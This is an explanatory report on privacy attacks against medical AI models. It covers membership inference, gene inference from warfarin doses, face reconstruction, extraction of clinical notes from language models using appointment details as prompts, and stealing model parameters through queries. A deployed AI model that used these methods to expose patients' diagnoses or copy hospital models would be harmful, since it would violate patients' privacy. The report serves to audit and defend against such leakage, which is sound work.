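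Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, cut the number of reference models to one or two. Their robust membership inference attack (RMIA) makes up for having fewer models by using other people's records as a comparison. Roughly, the attacker divides the hospital classifier's confidence in the patient's X-ray by the reference models' average confidence in it. If these are 94% and 73%, the result is 1.29. The attacker does the same for many other X-rays to see how large a result to expect by chance. The patient's score is the share of those X-rays with a smaller result than theirs, and a high score suggests that the patient's X-ray was in the training data.

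With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69, while offline LiRA had 0.53, which is close to guessing. With 254 reference models, half of them trained on the target record, both attacks reached 0.72. RMIA's main advantage in overall performance is therefore that it needs fewer reference models.

An outsider may not have data similar to the hospital's. Every attack that Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested became weaker when the reference models were trained on a different dataset, though RMIA still did best. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings, no attack can succeed unless the attacker has many more samples from the population than the developers trained on. It also warns that current attacks may not make full use of what an attacker knows. As with evasion, a failed attack is only weak evidence that a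 model is safe.

More detailed answers could give an attacker more information. Some medical systems explain each prediction to doctors by highlighting parts of the image or naming medical concepts. Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023), in *Translating theory into practice*, tested models for skin lesions and diabetic eye disease. In theory, concept-based explanations could make a model up to 16% more vulnerable than highlighting does, but the added risk was negligible in more realistic attacks.

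### Measuring one patient's risk

A reviewer can train many models and calculate how exposed one record is across all of them. Knolle and colleagues assume that the logits follow bell curves, as LiRA does, which gives a formula for the attack's AUC on a single record:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{in} - \mu_{out}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{out}^2 + \sigma_{in}^2}}\right)$$

The numerator is how much training on the record raises the average logit, and the denominator is how much the logits vary for other reasons, such as which other patients were in the training data. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, converts the fraction into the AUC, which is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it.

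| | Mean logit, record in training data | Mean logit, record not in training data | Fraction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual patient | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.13 = 1.77 | 0.96 |
| Typical patient | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 / 1.13 = 0.09 | 0.54 |

If one patient in 1,000 is like the first and the rest are like the second, the average AUC is 0.536. Without the unusual patient it would be 0.535. Both round to 0.54, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the attack barely beats guessing.

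How often the attacker succeeds depends on the false-positive rate they accept, so an AUC of 0.96 doesn't mean that they are right 96% of the time. With these curves, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate would detect the unusual patient's X-ray in 57% of the models trained on it, and one who accepts 0.1% would detect it in 28%. For the typical patient, the figures would be about 1.4% and 0.15%.

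### An audit of seven clinical datasets

In the research that TUM announced, Knolle and colleagues applied the formula to seven clinical datasets. Two contained chest X-rays, and the others contained skin photographs, retina images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They took steps to prevent overfitting, and the models diagnosed new patients almost as well as published models did.

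They split the data by patient because splitting it by record had underestimated the risk in early tests. A model trained on one X-ray of a patient could respond to a similar X-ray of the same patient as if it had trained on that one too. Each patient's score was the AUC of their most exposed record, since linking one record to the model is enough to expose the patient. Taking the highest of several estimates inflates the scores a little. But with 200 models, the standard error for a record with no real exposure is only about 0.04, so chance can't explain scores close to 1.

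In every dataset, the attack did about as well as random guessing on average but was nearly perfect for a small number of patients. The averages did not show this, even at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

The number of exposed patients rose steeply as models got larger. The table shows the share of skin photographs with an AUC of at least 0.95. These photographs aren't labeled by patient, so the researchers treated each one as coming from a different patient.

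| Model | Image size | Highly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 pixels | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 10,000 |
| Transformer | 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same transformer design | 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

The larger models also diagnosed skin conditions much better. Knolle and colleagues attribute the rise in exposure to model capacity, but the biggest jump was between two transformers of the same design, the second of which used larger images, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. On the Stanford chest X-rays, exposure was lower overall but also rose with model size. The transformers diagnosed these X-rays less well than the convolutional networks did, so a hospital that chose a transformer would get more privacy risk and a worse classifier.

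Some groups of patients were overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in this group 126% more often than in the full dataset, Black patients 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often. Among the most exposed mammograms, findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common as in the full dataset, although the models had been trained only to estimate breast density and had never had access to the tumour findings.

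Groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset were the most likely to be heavily over-represented among the exposed records. The correlation between group size and exposure was weak to moderate, so size explains only part of the difference.

The attack can work without the full record. For the emergency-department models, the researchers kept only 20 of the 64 items, including basics such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. For the electrocardiogram models, they kept one of the 12 signals. The attack generally became less successful, but some patients still had high scores.

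In a more realistic test, Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray classifiers that anyone can download, one trained on the Stanford X-rays and the other on those from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They used RMIA with a single public reference model trained on a third dataset, so they didn't need to train any models or use specialised hardware. The attack had an AUC of 0.61 on the Stanford classifier and 0.65 on the other.

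For each classifier, the researchers counted 25,000 X-rays from its own hospital as members and 25,000 from the other hospital as non-members. They caution that the results are not directly comparable with those of standard tests, which draw both groups from the same dataset, although they expect a real attacker to face this kind of mismatch. A classifier may be more confident about images from its own hospital, even for patients whose images were not used to train it. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from telling the hospitals apart.

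The patient-level scores are probably somewhat too high, because the audit's models all drew their training data from the same fixed pool. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*. Models trained from one pool share many records and behave more alike than models trained on fresh patients would. This makes the variances in the formula too small and the AUC too high. If each model uses half of the pool, as in the audit, the measured variance may be only half of the true one.

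Doubling the variances in the example above lowers the unusual patient's AUC from 0.96 to 0.89. A patient at the audit's 0.95 threshold would drop to about 0.88, and only those who originally scored 0.99 or more would stay above 0.95. This correction may be too large, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training and not from the choice of patients. Jälkö and colleagues found that the simple correction overcorrected on census data, but did not test it on the audit's datasets. The correction would reduce the number of patients who count as highly exposed, but the same patients would still be the most exposed because it shrinks all the scores in the same way.

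### Clinical notes without names

Hospitals often remove names and other identifiers before they share records. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this prevents membership inference. They trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries to assign diagnosis and procedure codes, then attacked it. The attack had an AUC of 0.79, and its true-positive rate was 47 percentage points above its false-positive rate. An average that high means the leak affected many patients, whereas the averages in the seven-dataset audit were close to guessing.

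Removing names from the training records doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker who has a copy of a patient's note can strip out the identifiers in the same way, submit the rest and study the model's answer. De-identification does reduce a separate risk by making it harder for someone who finds the notes to tell whose they are.

When the researchers cut the maximum length of each note from 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,500, the attack's AUC fell slightly, to 0.76, but the classifier also became less accurate. Halving the number of training notes lowered the AUC to 0.75. This is surprising, because Shokri and colleagues had found that their attack on image classifiers worked better when the training set was smaller.

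Sarkar and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write synthetic notes from key phrases in the real ones. Synthetic notes that were nearly as useful for training as the originals raised similar privacy concerns.

### Why models memorise unusual records

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how strongly a training algorithm memorises a record's label as

$$\mathrm{mem} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with it}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

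If models diagnose an X-ray correctly 95% of the time when they were trained on it and 30% of the time when they were not, the X-ray's memorisation score is 0.65. A typical X-ray scores close to zero, because a model can learn to diagnose it from thousands of similar images.

Feldman argues that a model often has to memorise unusual records to be as accurate as possible. Suppose only one X-ray in the training data shows a particular rare chest shape. Memorising it will help to diagnose similar patients if there are any in the future, but there may be none. The training algorithm can't tell which from a single example, and if it ignores all such examples, the model will do badly on the rare types of patient that do appear again.

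This matters when the data has a long tail, meaning that many rare types together make up a sizeable share of cases. Feldman gives a mathematical example with 50,000 training records, where the frequency of each type falls steadily with its rank. About 17% of the records are the only one of their type. An algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable. The calculation assumes that the algorithm can't predict the label of a rare type without having seen an example of it.

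Experiments on real networks support the theory. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled images, but also images that significantly improve accuracy on similar new images. Limiting memorisation therefore reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. This applies to differential privacy, which limits memorisation by putting a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change a model.

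The theory also explains how a model can leak without having overfitted much. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training records and accuracy on new ones. If a model completely memorises one record in 1,000 and no others, the gap is only 0.1 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at low false-positive rates than their models for ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs, even though the CIFAR-10 models had the smaller gap. All the models had perfect accuracy on their training images, but the CIFAR-10 models classified about 90% of new images correctly and the ImageNet models about 65%.

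In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that the most exposed CIFAR-10 images included atypical ones, such as a boat on land, and mislabelled ones, such as people labelled "truck". In a hospital, the equivalent of a mislabelled image would be an X-ray filed with the wrong diagnosis. A clerical error could therefore make a patient with ordinary lungs easy to identify as a member of the training set.

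Tobaben and colleagues, in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024), found that average vulnerability falls steadily as the number of examples in each category rises. But they estimate that protecting the most exposed records by adding examples would take an extremely large dataset.

### Do averages mislead reviewers?

Knolle and colleagues say average results can severely underestimate the risk to individuals, and that audits should report results for each patient. The best evidence from outside medicine is an experiment by Aerni and colleagues, which used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 4% of training images across the whole dataset, but for the most exposed image it succeeded 99.9% of the time.

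They also describe an absurd system that would pass the usual tests. It reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a dataset of 50,000 people, this would raise the true-positive rate by a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Adding more people would make the increase even smaller, though that one person would still have no privacy. Measuring at a low false-positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, doesn't fix this, because the true-positive rate is still an average over all members.

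Averages can also overstate the risk. Testers often pool many people's scores and apply one cut-off to all of them. Jälkö and colleagues show that the false-positive rate then varies widely from person to person, even if it is 0.1% overall. In their experiments, pooling made the average risk look higher than it was. They propose rescaling each person's scores before pooling, which brought the results close to the true average.

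The claim is therefore right when a reviewer wants to know whether any patient is at serious risk. An average is still useful for estimating how many members an attacker could identify by checking a long list of people. The risk to the most exposed patient is a poor guide to that number, because other patients may be much less exposed. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the success rate was 99.9% for the most exposed image but 63% across the 500 most exposed. A reviewer can answer both questions from the number of patients above each level of risk, which Knolle and colleagues report.

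Patient-level scores measure how detectable each patient is across many models trained in the same way, but the hospital deploys only one. A patient with an AUC of 0.96 might be hard to detect in that model, and a patient with a lower score might be easy to detect. The scores are therefore a better guide to whether a training method is safe than to what a single trained model leaks.

They also take a lot of computing. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take around 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and they shrank most images to 64 × 64 pixels to reduce the computation. Training a very large model 200 times would be impractical. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) offers a quick first check that flags high-risk records without training any extra models.

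Aerni and colleagues suggest planting 500 deliberately mislabelled images in the training data and attacking only those. This closely matched the result for the most exposed real image, using 64 models instead of 20,000. However, as Jälkö and colleagues point out, real records may be more or less vulnerable than the planted ones. The method can show a hospital that its training process exposes unusual patients, but it can't identify them.

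## Can medical details or whole records be recovered from a model?

A membership attacker already has the patient's record and learns only whether the model was trained on it. Other attackers want information they don't have, such as a missing diagnosis, a person's face or a whole clinical note. Researchers use the names of these attacks inconsistently, so the table sorts the attacks by what the attacker starts with and what they get.

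| Attack | The attacker starts with | What comes out | Is it about a real person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Most of one person's details | A guess at a missing detail | Yes, but the guess may rest on patterns that hold for everyone |
| Model inversion | A category the model recognises | A typical input for that category | Only if the category is a single person |
| Training-data extraction | A prompt, often the start of a record | Text or codes from the training data | Yes, if the output is specific to one person |

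### Inferring a gene from a dose

The drug warfarin makes blood less likely to clot. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes, and a wrong dose can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, background and medical history. Their attack, which they called model inversion, is classed here as attribute inference because the attacker wants one missing detail about a known person.

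The model was a linear regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each detail. The researchers fitted it to 2,644 patients and set aside another 853. Their attacker could query the model and knew a patient's age, race, height, weight and stable dose (the one doctors had eventually settled on). In a stronger version, the attacker knew everything in the record except the genes. The attacker also knew how common each value was and how far off the model's predictions tended to be.

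The main target was one position in a gene called VKORC1, where a person has the genotype G/G, A/G or A/A. The attack works as follows:

1. List every possible complete record that matches what the attacker knows about the patient.
2. Run each one through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight, which is higher if its values are common and if the predicted dose is close to the patient's real dose.
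4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the highest total.

In symbols, the attacker picks the genotype v that maximises

$$\sum_{x:\,x_t = v} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here x is a candidate record, $x_t$ is its genotype, f(x) is the predicted dose and y is the real dose. π is the probability of the real dose given the predicted one, and $p_i$ is how common each value in the record is.

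As an example with invented numbers, suppose a patient takes 21 mg a week and the attacker knows everything but the genotype, which leaves three candidate records. Suppose also that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg.

| Genotype | Share of people | Predicted dose | Fit with real dose | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 0.11 | 0.04 | 8% |
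| A/G | 34% | 32 mg | 0.55 | 0.19 | 35% |
| A/A | 30% | 22 mg | 1.00 | 0.30 | 57% |

Using the model, the attacker changes their guess from G/G to A/A and raises their chance of being right from 36% to 57%.

The real results were similar. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype was right 36% of the time, and the attack was right up to 58% of the time. Even a model trained specifically to predict the genotype was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right for 75% of patients.

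The attack on VKORC1 was only about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients left out of it, so most of the gain had little to do with whose records trained the model. Shokri and colleagues argue that the attack isn't necessarily a privacy breach, because the link between the gene and the dose holds for all patients. They add that an attacker can't tell which guesses benefit from the small extra accuracy without already knowing who was in the training data.

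The objection is right that staying out of the dataset would have protected a patient very little. But an attacker with the model and the patient's dose can still guess the gene better than one with only the dose and general statistics. The model also leaked a little about the training patients themselves, since the difference between the two groups persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues divided the patients in 100 other ways.

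The researchers also tested differential privacy by adding noise during training, where lower values of a setting called epsilon mean more noise. With epsilon at 1 or below, the attack was no better on training patients than on others, and it beat guessing by only about 5 points for VKORC1. They then simulated 90-day clinical trials with the noisy models and found that enough noise to hide the link between gene and dose also made the models worse at dosing. With epsilon at 5 or below, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard care, in which every patient starts on the same dose.

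### What does the model add?

To measure how much a model leaks, a tester has to know how well an attacker would do without it. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared several published attacks with imputation, which fills in a missing value from the records of similar people. The attacks mostly did no better than imputation, and some did worse than always guessing the most common value.

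They then gave the attackers a more realistic task. Each attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 training patients. The records came from an expanded version of the Texas hospital data that Shokri and colleagues had attacked, in which about 28% of patients were Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 picks were right, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had.

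| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

In the white-box attack, the attacker looks inside the network for the neurons (its small computing units) whose activity is most correlated with being Hispanic. An attacker who has 5,000 records gains little from the model. With only 50 records, an attacker can't do better than chance by imputation (inferring the missing value from the other data), but is right half the time with a copy of the model.

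Jayaraman and Evans also looked for individuals whom the model put at particular risk. On average, about 76 patients were rated unlikely to be Hispanic by imputation but very likely to be by the white-box attack, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. After the researchers removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 were still exposed, and about 11 other patients had become exposed. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 didn't help either. The white-box attack was right for 49% of its picks among training patients and 48% among others, so it relied on patterns in the population rather than memorized records.

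This limits what a membership inference test can rule out. If a model passes, an attacker should be little better at inferring details about training patients than about other patients, but may still infer a lot about both. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who argues that such inference should count as a privacy risk whenever it makes guesses about an individual more accurate, even if that person's data was never used.

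Removing a patient's record or adding noise can reduce what a hospital's model reveals about that patient, but neither reliably hides a pattern that thousands of patients share. When the useful pattern is also the sensitive one, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting who can use the model.

### Reconstructing a face

In model inversion, the attacker doesn't need any part of a record. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack on a face-recognition model whose categories were people's names. Given only a name and access to the model, the attack produced recognisable images of the person's face. The attacker searches for the image that the model most confidently labels with that name. The search is similar to an evasion attack, except that it doesn't start from a real photograph and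 has no limit on how far the pixels can change.

Shokri and colleagues explain that the attack produces roughly an average of the images in a category, not a photograph from the training data. The average is recognisable in this case because every image in the category shows the same person. When they attacked a model trained on CIFAR-10, whose categories are things like "truck" and "bird", they got blurs with no recognisable object. Our X-ray classifier is closer to the CIFAR-10 model. Inverting its "pneumonia" category would at best give a typical infected chest, not any particular patient's. A model that identified patients from their scans would be more vulnerable, because each category would contain only one person's images.

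Fredrikson and colleagues found that simple changes, such as rounding the confidence scores, could prevent their attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. But later attacks are stronger. In *The Secret Revealer*, Jia notes that early attempts to invert even simple neural networks had failed to produce convincing images, and presents an attack that has a high success rate on deep networks. The attack uses an image generator to limit its search to realistic images. A tester has to check that the output resembles the right person, because a good generator can produce a convincing face of someone who doesn't exist.

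### Extracting text from language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), memorisation means that a model's parameters encode particular training sequences, so that the model gives them very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a sequence.

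The usual test, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) explains, takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens:

$$P = \prod_{i=51}^{100} p(z_i \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{i-1})$$

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the chance falls to 0.5%, but an attacker who can try 500 times still has about a 92% chance of getting the passage at least once. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests make only one attempt per passage or always take the most likely token, so they may not reflect what an attacker could do.

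Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on a large language model in 2021, extracting hundreds of exact training passages, some rare and sensitive. Later work found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that passages repeated many times in the data are easier to extract. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to output training text.

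Newer models still memorise training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites a demonstration that attackers can get past a model's safeguards and extract large parts of copyrighted books almost word for word. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost exactly. However, popular books and public code may appear in training data many times, so these results are weaker evidence about whether a model would reproduce a clinical note that appears once.

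Matching text doesn't prove memorisation either. A model that has read thousands of clinical notes could complete "lungs clear, no wheezes" for a patient it has no data on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) deals with this by also testing similar passages that weren't in the training data. The tester calculates how likely the model is to generate these passages and uses the results to set a threshold. A training passage counts as extracted only if the model's probability of generating it is above the threshold.

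This problem is worse in medicine, where models are meant to make good predictions. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a model should suggest tuberculosis. The model shouldn't suggest it for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because a similar patient in the training data had it.

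### Changing the prompt

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests for foundation models trained on health records. Developers can adapt these general-purpose models to many tasks. Each patient's record is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, and the model learns to predict what comes next. The researchers tried the tests on EHRMamba2, which they trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified hospital records.

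The researchers first checked how closely the model could reproduce the next 100 codes of a patient's record. For 3,000 training patients, they gave it no information, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes. More information generally led to closer matches. But the closest matches were short records full of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, so a good match didn't mean anything sensitive had leaked.

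The next test looked for sensitive diagnoses directly. The researchers stripped the prompt of any code that referred to the condition, generated many continuations for each patient, and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. The table shows the results with 50 codes, and the AUCs compare patients with and without the condition.

| Condition | AUC, age only | AUC, 50 codes | Patients flagged | Flags that were right | Share of affected patients flagged |
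|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental illness | 0.60 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

The model flagged nobody when it was given only age. When it was given 50 codes, most of its flags for substance abuse and mental illness were correct, but it missed the great majority of patients with those conditions.

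Some of the correct predictions probably came from sound medical reasoning. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. But it also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls and gone home soon afterwards. The researchers considered this suspicious because the prompt contained no clear sign of alcohol abuse.

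To separate recall from general knowledge, the researchers changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If the model stops predicting the condition after a small change in age, it may have been recalling one particular patient. If it makes the same prediction for people of similar ages, it is more likely to be using a general pattern. In the two examples described in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed much the same at nearby ages. The model became less likely to predict alcohol abuse for older people.

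The test can suggest memorisation where there is none, because age is a risk factor for many diseases and a prediction can change with age for good medical reasons. It can also miss memorisation, because an unusual combination of drugs and procedures might be enough for the model to reproduce a patient's diagnosis even after the age changes.

The other tests found little leakage. A classifier trained on the model's embeddings (its internal numerical summaries of patients) did no better than chance at identifying sensitive diagnoses, and a membership inference attack on 10,000 records found no significant difference between training patients and others. The researchers also prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these prompts gave worrying results, but one prompt included sedative dependence and the other a manic episode,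 so the attacker would already have known something sensitive about the patient.

### Comparing patients with matched strangers

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found much more leakage from a model trained on clinical notes. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an existing language model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 family practices in the United States. The notes still contained names and dates. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive conditions: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or a past abortion.

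The researchers varied how much the attacker knew, from facts an acquaintance might know to part of the patient's latest note. They had the model write a clinical note and measured how much of it matched the patient's real notes, counting only matches of at least 30 tokens in a row. With only public facts such as age, gender and occupation, 4.8% of the text matched. When the prompt included the start of the patient's latest note, with the reason for the visit and the history of the illness, 85.6% matched.

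The biggest increase came when the attacker knew the patient's name and date of birth, along with the date, provider's name and practice location of their last appointment. Billing staff or a relative could see all of these in an appointment reminder. With this information, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage, and those notes drew on an average of 2.8 of the patient's real notes. The prompt probably works so well partly because notes in the training data begin with the same details.

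To test for recall of diagnoses, the researchers selected 400 patients for each condition. Half had notes in the training data and half didn't, and within each half about 100 had the condition and 100 didn't. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. If the model's predictions relied only on common patterns, they should be equally accurate for patients inside and outside the training data. The table shows the average across the six conditions.

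| What the attacker knows | AUC for training patients | Advantage over other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Public facts, name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Details of last appointment | 0.74 | 0.22 |

With the appointment details, the model's AUC was about 0.52, close to chance, for patients outside the training data, so nearly all of its success with training patients came from having learned from their notes. The leak was worst for abortion (AUC 0.91) and HIV (0.82).

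These figures cover only generated notes that mentioned the condition at all, which was about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV across all levels of attacker knowledge. When the attacker had the appointment details, every note that disclosed HIV was right, but almost half of the test patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% in the training data. In a group with a rate that low, even a few false disclosures could outnumber the true ones.

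The amount of copied text also exaggerates the harm. With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient doesn't have. In the part of the note that reviews each body system, the figure was about 87.5%. About 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. An audit that counted every match as a leak would give a routine phrase such as "negative for chest pain" the same weight as an HIV diagnosis.

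Repetition within one patient's notes is more worrying. Doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next, so the model is trained on the same private details repeatedly. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

Ronaghi and colleagues say their results show that serious leakage can happen, not how common it is. Removing names before training might have reduced the leakage. The further training that turns a language model into a chatbot might have reduced it too, although that training could also make the model more likely to answer an attacker's questions. Earlier, in 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues had used simple fill-in-the-blank prompts on a model called BERT that had been trained on hospital notes, and failed to recover meaningful patient information.

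### Planting labels that nobody could guess

Matching can't remove every difference between patients, so a model might do better on the training group for some reason other than recall. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, avoided this problem by training the model on information unrelated to medicine. They randomly assigned half of the patients the label A and half the label B, and added the label to the end of each record. Because the labels were random, clinical knowledge couldn't help the model guess which one a patient had. Security researchers call planted data like this a canary.

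The researchers trained a fairly small model on the MIMIC-IV records of 228,508 patients, with these labels added. They then gave it each patient's record and checked which label it favoured. To make sure the test could detect memorisation, they also overfitted a model to only 1,000 patients. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the models' scores separated patients labelled A from those labelled B.

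| Model | Training patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Full dataset, at its best on new patients | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The full model had memorised a little. At its best, it gave a probability above 55% to the correct label for 30,529 training patients and to the wrong label for 22,311. Without memorisation, the two numbers should be about equal. But it gave a probability above 75% to the correct label for only one patient, and to the wrong label for one other. The leakage was weak on average, and there was also no group of patients whose labels an attacker could confidently infer.

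Two other tests, on a matching model trained without the labels, found no reliable way to recover a patient's information. In one, the researchers gave the model up to 400 tokens of a record and had it predict the next 100. Its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for others. More context improved its predictions for both groups, so an audit that looked only at training patients could have mistaken good prediction for memorisation.

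In the other test, the researchers tried to recover depression diagnoses. They used 300 patients with depression whose records were in the training data and 300 whose records were not. For each patient, they took the shortest opening of the record that no other training patient shared. This was enough to single out the patient but usually contained few medical clues. They then generated 20 continuations from each opening. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. It also appeared in 11–12% of continuations for patients who had never had the diagnosis. An attacker who saw depression in the output would therefore have learned very little about the patient.

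The depression test could have missed some memorization, because about a third of these patients had their first depression code more than 1,000 tokens into the record, where the generated text might not reach. The label test measures how well a model memorizes an arbitrary letter at the end of a record, which may differ from how well it memorizes a rare diagnosis in the middle. To use the label test, a hospital would also have to train a second model with the labels added, although in this case the two models made predictions of similar quality.

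The model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested has about 180 times as many parameters as this one. It was also trained on notes that contained patients' names and a lot of repeated text, while MIMIC-IV is de-identified. Any of these differences could explain why it leaked so much more, and neither study varied them separately. Stibbe and colleagues suggest planting labels in models of different sizes, with different amounts of data and training, to find out which conditions carry the most risk.

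## What do a model's answers reveal about the model itself?

An attacker can also use the answers of a hospital's classifier to copy its behaviour, solve for its parameters, or infer how the developers designed and trained it. This is called model extraction, or model stealing. It can succeed without exposing any patient's record, but having a copy may make it easier for the attacker to expose those records or cause wrong diagnoses.

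How good a copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants it for. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish accuracy from fidelity in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. An accurate copy performs the task about as well as the original, while a faithful copy gives the same answer as the original to every input, including the wrong answers. A company that wants a free X-ray classifier needs only an accurate copy, but someone looking for X-rays that the hospital's classifier will misread needs one that makes the same mistakes.

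### Solving for the parameters

Parameters are easiest to recover from a logistic regression, a common type of model in medicine that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability p. Converting p to a logit undoes the last step and leaves the sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta$$

The attacker chooses the d input values x and sees the probability p. Only the d weights w and the constant β are unknown, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. If the model returns exact probabilities, d + 1 queries are enough to recover all the unknowns, provided that no equation follows from the others.

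Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted, using only whether they live alone and how many times they have been admitted before. With two inputs, the attacker needs three queries.

| Lives alone | Earlier admissions | Model's answer | Logit | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (0) | 0 | 11.9% | −2.0 | β = −2.0 |
| Yes (1) | 0 | 26.9% | −1.0 | Weight for living alone = 1.0 |
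| No (0) | 1 | 18.2% | −1.5 | Weight per admission = 0.5 |

The attacker can now work out the model's answer for anyone. A patient who lives alone and has had three admissions has a logit of 0.5, or a 62% risk. Rounding the answers to whole percentages would barely help the hospital, because the attacker would still calculate 61% for this patient.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, recovered logistic regressions built on a range of public datasets this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices. The cost depends on the number of input features, not the number of training records.

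The researchers also attacked two commercial services that host customers' models, targeting only models in their own accounts. Each copy they extracted matched the original on every input they tested.

| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
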